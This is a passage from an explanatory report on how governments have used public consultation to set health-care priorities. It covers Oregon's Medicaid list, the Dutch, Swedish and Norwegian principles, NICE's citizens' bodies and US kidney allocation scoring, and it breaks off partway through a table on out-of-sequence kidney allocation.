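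After deliberating, jurors gave more priority to patients who already had illnesses related to obesity. Volunteers who had not served on a jury seemed to give these patients less priority when they simply repeated the survey. The groups were too small for a proper statistical test. But if the result is typical, a large survey would reveal most of what a jury recommends, and the jury's main contribution would be to explain it.

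Researchers can also use the two methods in sequence, as with NICE's severity dialogue and the study due in 2027. If they hold the discussion first, they can find out which considerations people raise, which words confuse them and which facts they lack. *Public views on health care rationing* describes one way to do this, in which groups of about six discuss four imaginary patients and researchers identify the ethical principles behind their comments. Someone still has to choose what goes into the survey. Cutting the Dutch forum's 16 criteria to seven, the number in the Australian experiment, would itself be a judgement about what matters.

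When a jury and a survey disagree, the agency should first check that both answered the same question. It can then test whether information explains the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of survey respondents would put smokers last but only 30% of jurors would. Researchers could give a random half of a new survey sample the main facts that the jurors learned:

- If support in that half falls to about 30%, the facts probably explain the difference, and the agency has good grounds for preferring the jury's answer.
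- If it stays at 50%, something else moved the jurors. A second jury with different witnesses and facilitators would help to show whether it was the arguments or the way the organisers ran the first one.

If a second jury reaches the same view and informed survey respondents still don't, the agency has to judge the jurors' arguments for itself. It could adopt the jury's position because the reasons are good, but it could not claim that most of the public agrees. It should publish both results and explain its choice. Averaging the two results would give 40%, which describes neither the public's current view nor the jurors' view after discussion.

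## Turning public views into national rules

Officials who have survey results or a jury's report still have to write a rule, and governments have approached this in two ways. Oregon and England set up bodies that consulted the public while deciding which treatments to fund. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway first appointed commissions to write general principles. *Priority setting in health care* (Sabik and Lie, 2008) compared eight such efforts and found little evidence that a set of principles had affected health policy. It also did not find that the efforts had led to the open public participation their founders wanted.

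### Oregon asks its residents

In 1987, Oregon's legislature moved money within Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, from organ transplants to care during pregnancy. In *Retracing the Oregon trail*, Ham (1998) describes how the death of a seven-year-old boy waiting for a bone marrow transplant prompted a wider reform, led by John Kitzhaber, a doctor turned politician. A 1989 law set out to extend Medicaid from people with incomes below 58% of the federal poverty line to everyone below the line. To keep the cost down, the programme would cover fewer treatments rather than fewer people.

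A Health Services Commission of 11 members, five of them doctors, had to rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would then decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, but it could not change the order.

The law also told the commission to involve the public. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined how it did so in a 1992 evaluation, which Terdal (2024) later submitted to the state legislature in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. The commission held 12 hearings, where about 275 people testified, often in favour of a particular service. A non-profit organisation ran 47 community meetings for about 1,000 people, who watched a slide show, answered questions about eight imaginary cases and discussed what they valued in health care. Researchers also interviewed 1,001 residents by telephone about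 how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations.

All three methods had problems. Health care providers made up 69% of those at the community meetings. Participants sorted nine kinds of care into essential, very important and important, but nobody tabulated the results. The commission instead got a list of values from the meetings, including prevention, quality of life, equity, cost-effectiveness and personal responsibility. Almost everyone could agree with such a list because it included no rule for resolving conflicts between the values. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the OTA evaluation, reports that the survey took about 4,500 calls to complete its 1,001 interviews, and that little is known about the people who refused.

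### The first list

The commission's first method was close to a cost-per-QALY calculation:

score = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Treatments with the lowest scores came first. The net benefit combined the survey with doctors' predictions. Doctors estimated how likely patients were to be healthy, ill or dead five years later, with and without treatment, and the survey supplied a value for each kind of illness. For children with chronic ear infections, for example, the average value was 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a net benefit of 0.241. The operation cost $1,500 and the benefit lasted 69 years, so the score was

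$1,500 ÷ (0.241 × 69) ≈ $90 per quality-adjusted year.

The commission released a list based on this formula in May 1990 and soon abandoned it. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by commission staff members DiPrete and Coffman, explains that the list was dropped because it ranked cheap and effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, above moderately expensive treatments for very serious illnesses.

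To see how this happens, suppose, with invented numbers, that straightening a child's teeth costs $200 and improves her health by 0.01, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), for 60 years. That gains 0.6 of a quality-adjusted year, at about $330 per year. An operation that saves a life costs $40,000 and gains 0.8 for 30 years, or 24 quality-adjusted years at about $1,670 each. Ranking by cost per quality-adjusted year puts the teeth first, although the operation does 40 times as much good for each patient.

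This order would still produce the most health for the money if the figures were right. If people reject it, either the figures were wrong or people want something other than the most health for the money. Ubel and colleagues' experiments support the second explanation, but Oregon's figures were also poor. OTA found that 381 of the 1,001 respondents gave inconsistent answers. Some rated using a wheelchair as worse than using a wheelchair and also needing help to eat. The average respondent considered stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea about as bad as severe burns over large areas of the body. That may be because the interviewers had told people to imagine every condition as permanent. When OTA's doctors checked the net benefit figures for 35 treatments, they found 22 hard to justify.

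Accounts also differ on who rejected the list. Sabik and Lie attribute its withdrawal to a public outcry, while DiPrete and Coffman say the list conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. Both may be true, but they imply different degrees of public influence on the outcome.

### Reworking the list by hand

For its second attempt, the commission divided treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories itself, taking account of what people had said at the meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, then maternity care. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by net benefit. It then went through the list line by line and moved any treatments that seemed out of place.

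Staff thought this last step had moved about a quarter of the treatments, but OTA found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. The adjustments also decided whether the state would pay for 60 treatments, half of which moved above the eventual cut-off and half below it. OTA concluded that the commissioners' judgement was the main influence on the final order and that cost had little effect. The survey, the most novel part of the exercise, mattered much less than the commission had intended.

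The commission published its list of 709 treatments in May 1991. At the end of June, the legislature voted to increase Medicaid spending by 10% and to fund the first 587 (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

### The federal government says no

Oregon needed a federal waiver because its plan did not follow Medicaid's ordinary rules. On 3 August 1992, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused to grant one until Oregon changed the list. In its letter, which Terdal also submitted, HHS wrote that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's. HHS considered this incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had just come into force.

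HHS objected mainly to the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to underestimate the quality of life of people who have it, and the commission itself had noticed that respondents who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than others did. Oregon's lawyers did not dispute that this bias had entered the list, but argued that its effect was limited. HHS replied that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one of them 161 places.

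That calculation shows that the survey affected the list, but not how much of the effect came from bias against disabled people. OTA ran a more relevant test by using only the answers of people who had experienced each condition. If net benefit alone had determined the order within categories, 45 treatments would have moved ten or more places and six would have gained or lost coverage. On this evidence, the bias was real but fairly small. However, HHS was enforcing a law against discrimination, and even a small bias could be illegal.

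The department had other objections that did not depend on the survey. Commissioners had cited "quality of life" and "ability to function" as reasons for moving treatments by hand, which in its view also favoured people without disabilities. It also objected that Oregon would have paid for liver transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis (line 366) but not for alcoholic cirrhosis, a liver disease caused by drinking (line 690). HHS could find no medical reason for the difference and regarded alcoholism as a disability. It suggested that Oregon could instead require evidence that a patient had enough support to stay sober. People at the community meetings had wanted low priority for illnesses related to alcohol and drugs, so on this point the law overrode a public preference.

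The commission removed the survey data and revised the list. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The original letter was less strict and allowed any neutral factor that did not take disability into account or particularly exclude disabled people. With most measures of health outcomes gone, the commissioners had to rely even more on their own judgement. DiPrete and Coffman say the public's values still influenced the list through that judgement. This is plausible, but nobody outside the commission could check it, whereas anyone could trace how a survey score had affected the first list.

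### What became of the Oregon plan

HHS granted the waiver on 19 March 1993, and coverage under the list began on 1 February 1994, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*. Medicaid enrolment rose by more than 100,000 over the next few years. Ham reports that the share of Oregonians without insurance fell from 18% in 1993 to 11% in 1996, partly because the economy was growing.

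The list probably contributed little to paying for this. *Rationing medical care* argues that Oregon did not really ration services and that leaving some of them out produced no substantial savings. DiPrete and Coffman cite an actuary's estimate that the funded treatments cost about 90% as much as the whole list, because much of the most expensive care ranks high and the state pays for any test needed to reach a diagnosis. The federal government was also reluctant to let Oregon move the cut-off upwards when money was short. Under the original plan, the public and its representatives would choose what to give up in a bad year, but they rarely got to make that choice.

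From 2008, a new formula made the commissioners' judgements more explicit. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes nine categories with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care of little consequence. The commission multiplies the weight by scores for the treatment's effect on health and suffering, its effects on other people and the vulnerability of its patients, and then by effectiveness and need:

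- schizophrenia: 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600
- a minor sprain: 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2

Commissioners had to move fewer than 5% of treatments by hand under this formula, compared with more than 70% under the old method. The low figure is weak evidence of progress because it mostly reflects how well the formula matches the judgment of the people who designed it. Oregon has held four rounds of community meetings, and its greater emphasis on prevention fits what people said at the first. But the weights of 95 for prevention and 75 for managing chronic disease did not come from a survey.

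The federal government has told Oregon that by 1 January 2027 it must stop using its ranked list to decide what Medicaid covers. In a February 2026 letter to legislators, the Oregon Health Authority said federal officials had confirmed that the state could no longer refuse a treatment because of its rank. The current list has 641 lines, of which the state funds 470 (Oregon Health Authority, *Notice of Intent*, 2026). From January, Medicaid will pay for any medically necessary treatment in a covered category, and the list will remain as guidance on what is necessary.

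According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*, the list's cut-off had not moved since 2012, and Medicaid will begin covering conditions such as fibromyalgia and tension headaches. The state expects the extra treatments to raise its payments to health plans by only 0.7%, which is further evidence that the list had not been saving much money.

### Principles in the Netherlands and Sweden

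Other governments tried to agree on principles before ranking anything. In 1990 the Dutch government set up a committee under the cardiologist Ad Dunning to decide what basic health insurance should cover. It proposed four tests, which Sabik and Lie describe as a series of sieves. A treatment had to be necessary, effective, efficient and something people could not reasonably pay for themselves. The committee called the last test individual responsibility, meaning responsibility for paying rather than for falling ill. Its example was routine adult dental care, which is necessary and effective but which most adults can afford.

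The committee had no lay members, and its tests left the difficult decisions open. Nearly every treatment passes the first test, because the committee counted almost any medical benefit as necessary. The third test depends on how much money a year of life is worth, a question the public might have helped answer.

Dutch patients now take part more directly in individual decisions. *Necessity under construction* describes the coverage advisory committee's discussion of eculizumab, a drug for rare diseases that cost far more than the reference value of €80,000 per QALY. After a patient's mother spoke, the committee was silent for some time. Such testimony gives a committee information about an illness that no survey can provide, but it does not represent the public. Nobody spoke for the patients who would lose care if the drug were covered. The citizens' forum of 2017 was partly an attempt to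 address this.

Sweden's commission, appointed in 1992, set out an "ethical platform" of three principles:

1. **Human dignity:** everyone has equal worth, whatever their personal characteristics or role in society.
2. **Need and solidarity:** resources should go first to those with the greatest needs, with particular attention to vulnerable people.
3. **Cost-effectiveness:** costs should be reasonable in relation to benefits.

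The Swedish principles are ranked, so a lower one cannot override a higher one. An agency that adds up QALYs might prefer curing many mild illnesses to treating a few severe ones, and the ranking is meant to prevent this. The commission rejected QALYs and wanted officials to compare costs only between treatments for the same condition.

Public opinion had virtually no role in the first commission's work, according to Sabik and Lie. A second committee, from 1994, tried harder to find out what people thought, but by then the public was responding to principles that already existed. *Prioritising, Ranking and Resource Implementation* describes the three principles as part of Swedish law, but practice has moved away from the commission's views, since the agency that decides on drug subsidies does use QALYs. General principles can last for decades partly because officials can reinterpret them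 without another vote.

### Norway's changing criteria

Norway has revised its principles more often. The first commission, led by the theologian Inge Lønning, reported in 1987 and ranked patients by severity alone, from emergencies at the top to treatments with no documented effect at the bottom. The second commission, ten years later, added the expected effect of treatment and its cost-effectiveness. It also tried to define which services were fundamental. For a service to qualify, a patient's risk of dying within five years had to be more than 5–10%, treatment had to raise the chance of surviving that long by more than ten percentage points, and the cost had to be reasonable. This definition is clear for cancer but not much use for arthritis or depression, which rarely kill within five years. Sabik and Lie list lay people among the participants in the Norwegian work, but the second commission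 wanted groups of clinicians to set priorities within each specialty.

A third committee proposed aiming for "the greatest number of healthy life years for all, fairly distributed", as *A new proposal for priority setting in Norway* explains. Priority would rise with a treatment's health benefit and fall with the resources it used. The committee also wanted to prioritize people who would lose more health over their whole lives, an idea close to fair innings. Critics objected that this would disadvantage older patients, and the government went back to severity. Norway's criteria since 2016 have therefore been benefit, resources and severity.

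They still apply in 2026. The government decided in a 2025 white paper to keep them, and a report by the health committee of parliament (Stortinget), *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, shows broad support among the parties. A majority of the committee was wary of giving much weight to a treatment's wider effects on society, such as whether patients can return to work, because they feared that people with permanent disabilities would then come last. The 12-country vaccine survey suggests that part of the public would favour workers, so here too a principle conflicts with a popular view.

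The committee disagreed more about how the government had consulted people. It held a hearing with 28 organisations and received 30 written submissions. But members from three parties complained that the government had published the white paper on the last possible date, had not appointed a public commission first and did not seem to want a broad debate. They argued that patients who do not see the criteria as fair may lose trust in the health service.

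Norway has since created a National Council for Priority Setting and Sustainability, led by the physician and ethicist Ole Norheim. According to the University of Bergen's *BCEPS co-founder Ole F. Norheim appointed to lead new national council*, the council will encourage public debate and advise the government. Its task is to bring together health authorities, professional bodies, service users, researchers and businesses. It will therefore consult people who already have a stake in the system rather than a cross-section of the population. A separate committee, Utvalget om prioritering av folkehelsetiltak (2025), has advised on priorities in public health, which the white paper did not cover.

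### NICE's Citizens Council

England never had a commission on principles. NICE, founded in 1999, had to make decisions about particular drugs from the start, and it set up a Citizens Council to advise it on the ethical questions they raised. The council had 30 members, broadly representative of the adult population. NICE set each question, and the members discussed it in the style of a citizens' jury and reported to NICE's board. Topics included incentives for healthy behaviour, how to count future costs and benefits, and trade-offs between equity and efficiency. The last report, in November 2015, was about using anonymised patient records.

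One of the council's early questions was whether age should affect NICE's decisions. Twenty-two members accepted that NICE could consider age when it indicates how risky a treatment is or how well it will work. Twenty-one rejected being more generous to people who have lived fewer years. Both were majorities of at least 70%, even if all 30 members voted. These votes are weak evidence of national opinion because the council was small and its members had spent days discussing the subject. But NICE could still use the members' reasons. Under its similar 2005 principles, a committee should not restrict treatment by age unless age was a guide to benefit or risk.

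The council voted against favouring the young, but NICE later introduced a severity modifier whose highest weight is easier for young patients to reach. The modifier does not formally contradict the vote, because it depends only on future health. That distinction may not matter much to a 70-year-old whose drug gets a lower weight.

### The rule of rescue

The council and NICE openly disagreed about the rule of rescue, the impulse to help an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever the cost. People will spend a fortune to reach a trapped miner, though the same money could prevent more deaths if spent on safety equipment. The equivalent in health care is paying any price for a dying patient's drug, though the money could do more good for patients nobody can identify.

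In 2006, most council members said that NICE should take the rule of rescue into account in exceptional cases. In its 2008 principles, NICE acknowledged that the impulse to rescue is powerful but decided not to adopt a separate rule, explaining that it must also consider present and future patients who are anonymous and have nobody to argue for them.

NICE's reason is strong, since the rule of rescue favours patients for being visible, which does not make them more deserving. The council's view can still be defended, because a society in which people can watch someone die for lack of a known treatment may lose something of value, and a limited exception would cost less than an open-ended rule. Soon afterwards, a public dispute led NICE to make an exception of its own, the 2009 rule for dying patients. That rule had a price limit and applied to groups of patients, so it was not strictly a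 rule of rescue, but NICE was responding to much the same feeling. A campaign about actual patients seems to have influenced NICE more than the considered advice of its own council did.

### From social value judgements to NICE Listens

NICE collected its ethical positions in *Social Value Judgements*, first published in 2005 and revised in 2008. The document drew on the council's reports and set out how NICE's committees should deal with age, self-inflicted illness and similar matters. In 2020, NICE replaced it with a short set of principles on its website.

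In *Exorcising the positivist ghost in the priority-setting machine*, Charlton and Weale (2021) object to the very idea of a social value judgement. They trace it to a period when logical positivism influenced welfare economists. This philosophy treats value statements as expressions of attitude that cannot be true or false, so an economist who believes it can analyse facts but has to get values from somewhere else, such as an official or a vote. Charlton and Weale argue that NICE inherited the language, though not necessarily the philosophy, and so lacks the words to explain its decisions properly. They would describe its work as practical public reasoning, in which people reflect on whether their principles for action fit together.

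The criticism affects how an agency uses the public's views. If values are open to reasoning, rather than simply inputs for a council to supply, 22 votes do not settle the matter. NICE has to consider why the 22 voted as they did and whether their reasons are consistent with its other rules. It came closer to this approach when it rejected the rule of rescue, because it answered the council with an argument. Charlton has also criticised the 2020 principles for explaining NICE's procedures more fully than the ethical grounds for its decisions. A statement that NICE consults widely does not explain why severe illness counts for 1.7 times as much.

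NICE began its next regular programme of public discussion, NICE Listens, in 2021, six years after the last council report. That year, 28 people discussed health inequalities. In 2022, 23 people considered whether NICE should take account of the environment, and the dialogues on choosing topics and on severity followed in 2023 and 2025. NICE recruits a new group for each subject and pays an outside company to run the meetings, while the Citizens Council was a standing body that worked on many subjects. New recruits are less likely to absorb the organisation's way of thinking, but they have no chance to build up expertise and are no longer there to ask what happened to their advice.

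The findings go to NICE's executives and board, who use them to "inform" its work. This has sometimes led to a definite result, such as the framework NICE now uses to decide which topics to cover. But participants in the dialogue behind that framework started from NICE's own criteria, so it is difficult to say what NICE would have done differently without their input.

### When the public changes a rule

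A useful test of public influence is whether opposite answers would have changed the rule. Oregon's telephone survey passes this test because different scores would have changed the order of the list. The influence of the community meetings is less certain. OTA thought the ranking of categories reflected the values people had expressed there, but the legislature had already put care during pregnancy ahead of transplants in 1987, two years before it asked the commission to consult anyone. The commission seems unlikely to have followed the participants if they had ranked pregnancy care low.

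The Citizens Council's vote on age probably made NICE's position easier to defend without changing it much. The Council's advice on the rule of rescue did not change NICE's rules, but it still mattered because NICE had to state publicly why it disagreed, and critics could then judge the reason. Public input matters less when nobody can tell what an agency did with it, as when Oregon's participants sorted nine kinds of care and nobody counted the results.

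The difference depends partly on how specific the answer is. A commission can claim to honour "equity" or "solidarity" with almost any list, but it has to decide whether and how to use a score of 0.37. However, specific answers also carry mistakes and prejudices straight into the rule. Oregon's survey had the clearest influence of any public input there, and federal lawyers removed it. When commissioners used their judgement instead, they could correct the public's errors, but they could also ignore the public without anyone noticing.

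Whether public views change a rule also depends on whether the agency has already decided and how much agreeing would cost. NICE could accept the council's view on age without spending anything, while a rule of rescue might have committed it to paying any price. Sweden asked for the public's opinion after writing its principles, and NICE commissioned its main survey on severity only after the severity modifier was in force. Public views can still change a rule at that stage, but the agency then has to admit that the existing one was wrong.

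Some of the largest changes came when people could see what a rule would do. Oregon withdrew its first list after publishing it, and Norway dropped the criterion of lifetime health loss after critics pointed out who would lose by it. Such objections come from people organised enough to make them, so they cannot replace a representative survey. But people seem to find it easier to recognise an unacceptable result than to come up with the principle that would have prevented it. That is a good reason to publish a draft list before asking people to approve the values behind it.

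## Building a scoring rule for kidneys in the United States

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which allocates donated organs in the United States, took from 2003 to 2014 to replace its rule for kidneys from deceased donors. (Separate algorithms arrange exchanges between living donors.) During that time, it held public forums, published drafts and estimated who would gain and lose under each option.

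In July 2012, 92,696 people were on the waiting list for a kidney, and about 11,000 a year received one from a deceased donor. Patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's had once come first, but better anti-rejection drugs made matching less important, and priority came to depend mostly on time spent waiting. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) gives two main objections to this. Some patients cannot survive as long a wait as others, and kidneys likely to last for decades often went to people with few years to live, while younger people outlived poorer kidneys and returned to the list for another.

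### Five options

OPTN's kidney committee ran more than 50 simulations. Its slides for the board, also titled *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, compare five options:

| Option | Life-years gained each year | Transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| Life years from transplant | 25,794 | 29% |
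| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching | 8,380 | 52% |

"Life years from transplant" ranks candidates by how much longer each would live with the kidney on offer than on dialysis. In a hypothetical case, a kidney would give a 35-year-old 28 more years instead of 14, and a 65-year-old 11 instead of 6. The 35-year-old comes first because he would gain 14 years, while the 65-year-old would gain five. Age matching puts candidates within 15 years of the donor's age ahead of everyone else, so older kidneys mostly go to older patients. Longevity matching offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of adult candidates likely to survive longest.

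The options that gained the most life-years also took the most transplants away from older patients. People over 55 made up 46% of the adults waiting, yet the top option would have given people over 50 only 10% of transplants. However, the objection OPTN reports from its forums was that the method was too complicated. A patient's place could change with every kidney, so hospitals would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date. Participants in a 2009 forum suggested age matching as a simpler alternative. The committee also tried sorting patients and kidneys into five bands each, but waiting times then differed too much between bands.

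OPTN eventually adopted longevity matching, the option with the smallest gain. Compared with age matching, it yields about 5,700 fewer life-years a year and moves 7% of transplants, or about 770, to people over 50. If nothing else differed between the two options, each transplant moved would mean about seven fewer life-years. The consultations OPTN lists were hearings, forums and requests for comments, which could not measure whether the public would accept that trade-off.

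The figure of 8,380 also overstates the benefit, because it counts all the years that recipients would live after a transplant, including those they would have lived on dialysis anyway. In the same simulations, the extra life per transplant, compared with staying on the list, was 5.01 years under the old rule and 5.27 under the new one. Multiplied by the number of transplants, the difference is about 2,100 years. Most of the 8,380 years therefore come from choosing recipients who would have lived longer with or without a new kidney.

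### How the adopted rule works

The rule uses one score for kidneys and another for patients. The kidney score originally combined ten facts about the donor, such as age, weight and cause of death. Since October 2024 it has left out the donor's race and hepatitis C status. The patient score, called estimated post-transplant survival, uses four facts: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For a patient aged 25 or over without diabetes, it is

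score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 if she has had a transplant + 0.130 if she is not yet on dialysis

A lower score means a longer expected life. The fifth of adults with the lowest scores get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, after the patients who are hardest to match, past organ donors and local children.

For the other kidneys, waiting time still matters most, earning patients one point a year. The main exception is patients whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor. The new rule gives them 202 points because they had been getting 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without such antibodies.

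OPTN invited public comment for 12 weeks in late 2012 and changed several details in response. For example, it limited a special consent requirement to the lowest-quality kidneys and let hospitals set their own blood-test limits for certain transplants between blood groups. It kept its plan to count the time patients had spent on dialysis before joining the waiting list, although eight comments opposed this. Ignoring that time would have harmed patients from ethnic minorities most, because they often join the list late.

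Sixteen comments concerned the survival score. Some objected to its use of age, others doubted its accuracy, and others worried that patients would move in and out of the favoured fifth. OPTN kept the score "without modification". Given two transplant recipients, the score correctly predicts which will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OPTN replied that it needed the score only to sort people into two broad groups, and that using every available medical fact would raise the figure to only about 71%. This is a fair defence of using just the four facts it chose, but it is less reassuring for a patient just outside the favoured fifth, because the score is least reliable at telling similar patients apart.

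The comment period therefore led to only minor changes in the rule. Objections had led to much larger changes earlier, when the committee was still choosing between options and had little to lose by dropping one.

### The age discrimination objection

Age matching failed on legal grounds. In KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, the committee's chair, John Friedewald, said the Department of Justice had objected. "We were told that could constitute age discrimination and be illegal," he said. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) instead attributes the objection to the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to the committee's records, federal officials thought a 15-year limit was arbitrary because a patient 16 years older than the donor is not clinically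 different from one 14 years older.

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars federally funded programmes from discriminating by age, but it has broad exceptions. The one that matters here allows a programme to use age if age is "necessary to the normal operation" of the programme or to an objective set by statute. Eidelson breaks this into two tests:

1. Age has to be a reasonable stand-in for something that is impractical to measure directly. HHS accepted that it was, because OPTN had no data on conditions such as heart disease, which become more common with age.
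2. The programme has to need that information. The statute tells OPTN only to distribute organs "equitably", which could support either side. But federal regulations also tell it to make the best use of organs and avoid wasting them, and ignoring survival would arguably get in the way of that.

An example that HHS discussed in 1979 counts against the legality of longevity matching. HHS said the Act would not allow a medical school to reject applicants aged 35 and over because they would have shorter careers. It reasoned that the school's purpose was to train competent doctors and that general appeals to efficiency were not enough. Eidelson thinks longevity matching differs because avoiding waste is an explicit part of OPTN's task, and he tentatively concludes that the matching is probably legal.

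Eidelson is much less convinced that the law can distinguish the survival score from age matching. Under the score too, some patients miss a better kidney because they are a year too old. If the score predicts survival better than age alone, the improvement comes from the other three facts it uses, so it does little to justify including age. Eidelson suggests that age received more deference because putting it beside diabetes made it look medical. If so, he writes, the decision was a "triumph of form over substance".

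The slides show how closely the score still follows age:

| Age of candidate | Share in the favoured fifth |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 96.7% |
| 26–35 | 80.6% |
| 36–45 | 43.8% |
| 46–55 | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 0% |

The zero follows from the formula. A 56-year-old who has no diabetes or earlier transplant and does not yet need dialysis scores 0.047 × 31 + 0.130 = 1.59, which is too high to qualify. A 25-year-old who has lost one transplant and spent ten years on dialysis scores 0.398 + 0.315 × ln 11 = 1.15 and qualifies.

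Age matching would have covered most kidneys, while the survival score directly affects only the best fifth. OPTN expected people over 50 to receive more transplants under the survival score. Some 50-year-olds qualify for the best kidneys and some younger patients with diabetes do not, which answers the complaint that age alone decides.

But age is decisive for anyone over 55, however healthy they are. Grimley Evans objected that age limits treat each person as average for their age, and that objection applies in full to these patients. Treating age as a medical predictor meets the legal objection, but leaves open whether a health system should favour people for having more years ahead. A defender of fair innings could argue openly that the young have a stronger claim because they have lived less. OPTN presented the score as a forecast, so it did not have to make that argument.

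Eidelson's deeper worry is the message such a rule sends to older people. In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency valued saving a person over 70 at about two-fifths less than the standard amount in two of its analyses, and pensioners came to a meeting wearing price tags that read "37% Off". They objected to the suggestion that they were worth less, though they did not dispute that older people have fewer years left. Under the Age Discrimination Act, the only question is whether a distinction serves its purpose, so their objection cannot be considered. Eidelson allows that officials may have preferred the survival score because it is less insulting than an explicit age rule. That is a respectable reason, but the score is less insulting partly because it makes the role of age harder to see.

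### Turning comparisons into weights

The new rule still divided patients into classes with sharp boundaries. OPTN later set out to replace the classes with a single score that adds up everything relevant about a patient, an approach it calls continuous distribution. To help choose the weight for each feature in the score, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two features at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

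Suppose a participant considers urgency three times as important as waiting time, waiting time twice as important as living near the donor hospital, and urgency nine times as important as nearness. Each row below gives the importance of one feature relative to the others:

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 70.5% |
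| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 20.5% |
| Nearness | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.38 | 9% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three numbers, and each weight is a geometric mean divided by the sum of all three means. The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent, since 3 × 2 is 6 and she said 9. If she had said 6, the weights would have been 67%, 22% and 11%. The method smooths out small contradictions like this.

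To score patients, OPTN would rate each one from 0 to 1 on every feature. With the weights in the table, a patient who is as urgent as possible but has just joined the list and lives far away scores 0.705. A patient who is not urgent but has waited as long as anyone and lives very close scores 0.205 + 0.09 = 0.295.

### The 2022 kidney exercise

Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports what happened when OPTN tried this with eight features, which made 28 pairs. Anyone could take part through OPTN's website between January and March 2022, and staff presented the exercise at 21 regional and committee meetings. It drew 431 people:

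| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% |
| Patients | 10% |
| Staff of organ procurement organisations | 8% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% |

Most of those counted as patients had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had, so people still waiting for a kidney had little say. Larkin warns the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey". It was closer to a public comment process that produced numerical results.

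Larkin also reports results with all six groups weighted equally. This stops hospital staff from dominating, but it gives the general public, about four people, a sixth of the total weight, so each of them has roughly 65 times as much influence as a hospital professional. Neither version estimates what Americans think, and no weighting could produce such an estimate from so few members of the public.

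Medical urgency ranked first and nearness last. The urgent patient was someone who could no longer have dialysis, and several participants pointed out that this person would die without a transplant. In other comments, participants suggested handling such cases through a separate exception process, and one opposed using urgency at all because it can be gamed.

Participants gave less priority to expected survival, the reason for the earlier redesign. They put urgent patients, children and patients who were very hard to match ahead of those who were an excellent match for a long-lasting kidney. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* similarly found that patients favour waiting time, urgency and quality of life, priorities that can conflict with getting the most benefit from each organ.

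But the features were hard to separate. One participant objected to comparing children with adults on expected survival, because children would be expected to live longer anyway. Another would always put former living donors first, considering them the most deserving, and a third wanted to know whether an urgent patient's own behaviour had caused the urgency. As in surveys about age, people were judging the patient they imagined as well as the feature they were asked about.

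OPTN had not promised to adopt the resulting weights. The committee was to consider them alongside its own ratings, the written comments and the law, and then choose which combinations to simulate.

### Kidneys that bypass the list

The kidney score is unfinished. The committee stopped work on it in July 2025 (OPTN, 2025). The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, explains in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it ordered a pause until OPTN had dealt with organs going to patients outside the official order. The 2014 framework therefore remains in use, and HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) reports no restart.

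Normally an organ procurement organisation, the local body that recovers organs from donors, offers each kidney to patients in the order of the list. When it goes out of sequence, it skips ahead to a hospital it expects to accept the kidney, and that hospital can give the kidney to any of its patients. The usual justification is that a kidney deteriorates while hospitals turn it down, and may be discarded.

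*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) found that 4,595 kidneys were allocated out of sequence in 2024, or 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. The practice had spread quickly. Procurement organisations typically abandoned the list at position 466 in 2020 and at position 29 by 2024. The researchers link the growth to new federal targets for the number of organs transplanted and to changes in 2021 that made allocation more complicated.

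To find out whether poor kidneys explained it, they looked at 4,313 donors who had one kidney go to a patient in sequence and the other out of sequence. Since both kidneys came from the same person, they should have been of similar quality, and recipients' survival did not differ significantly. The recipients themselves did differ:

| | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
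| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
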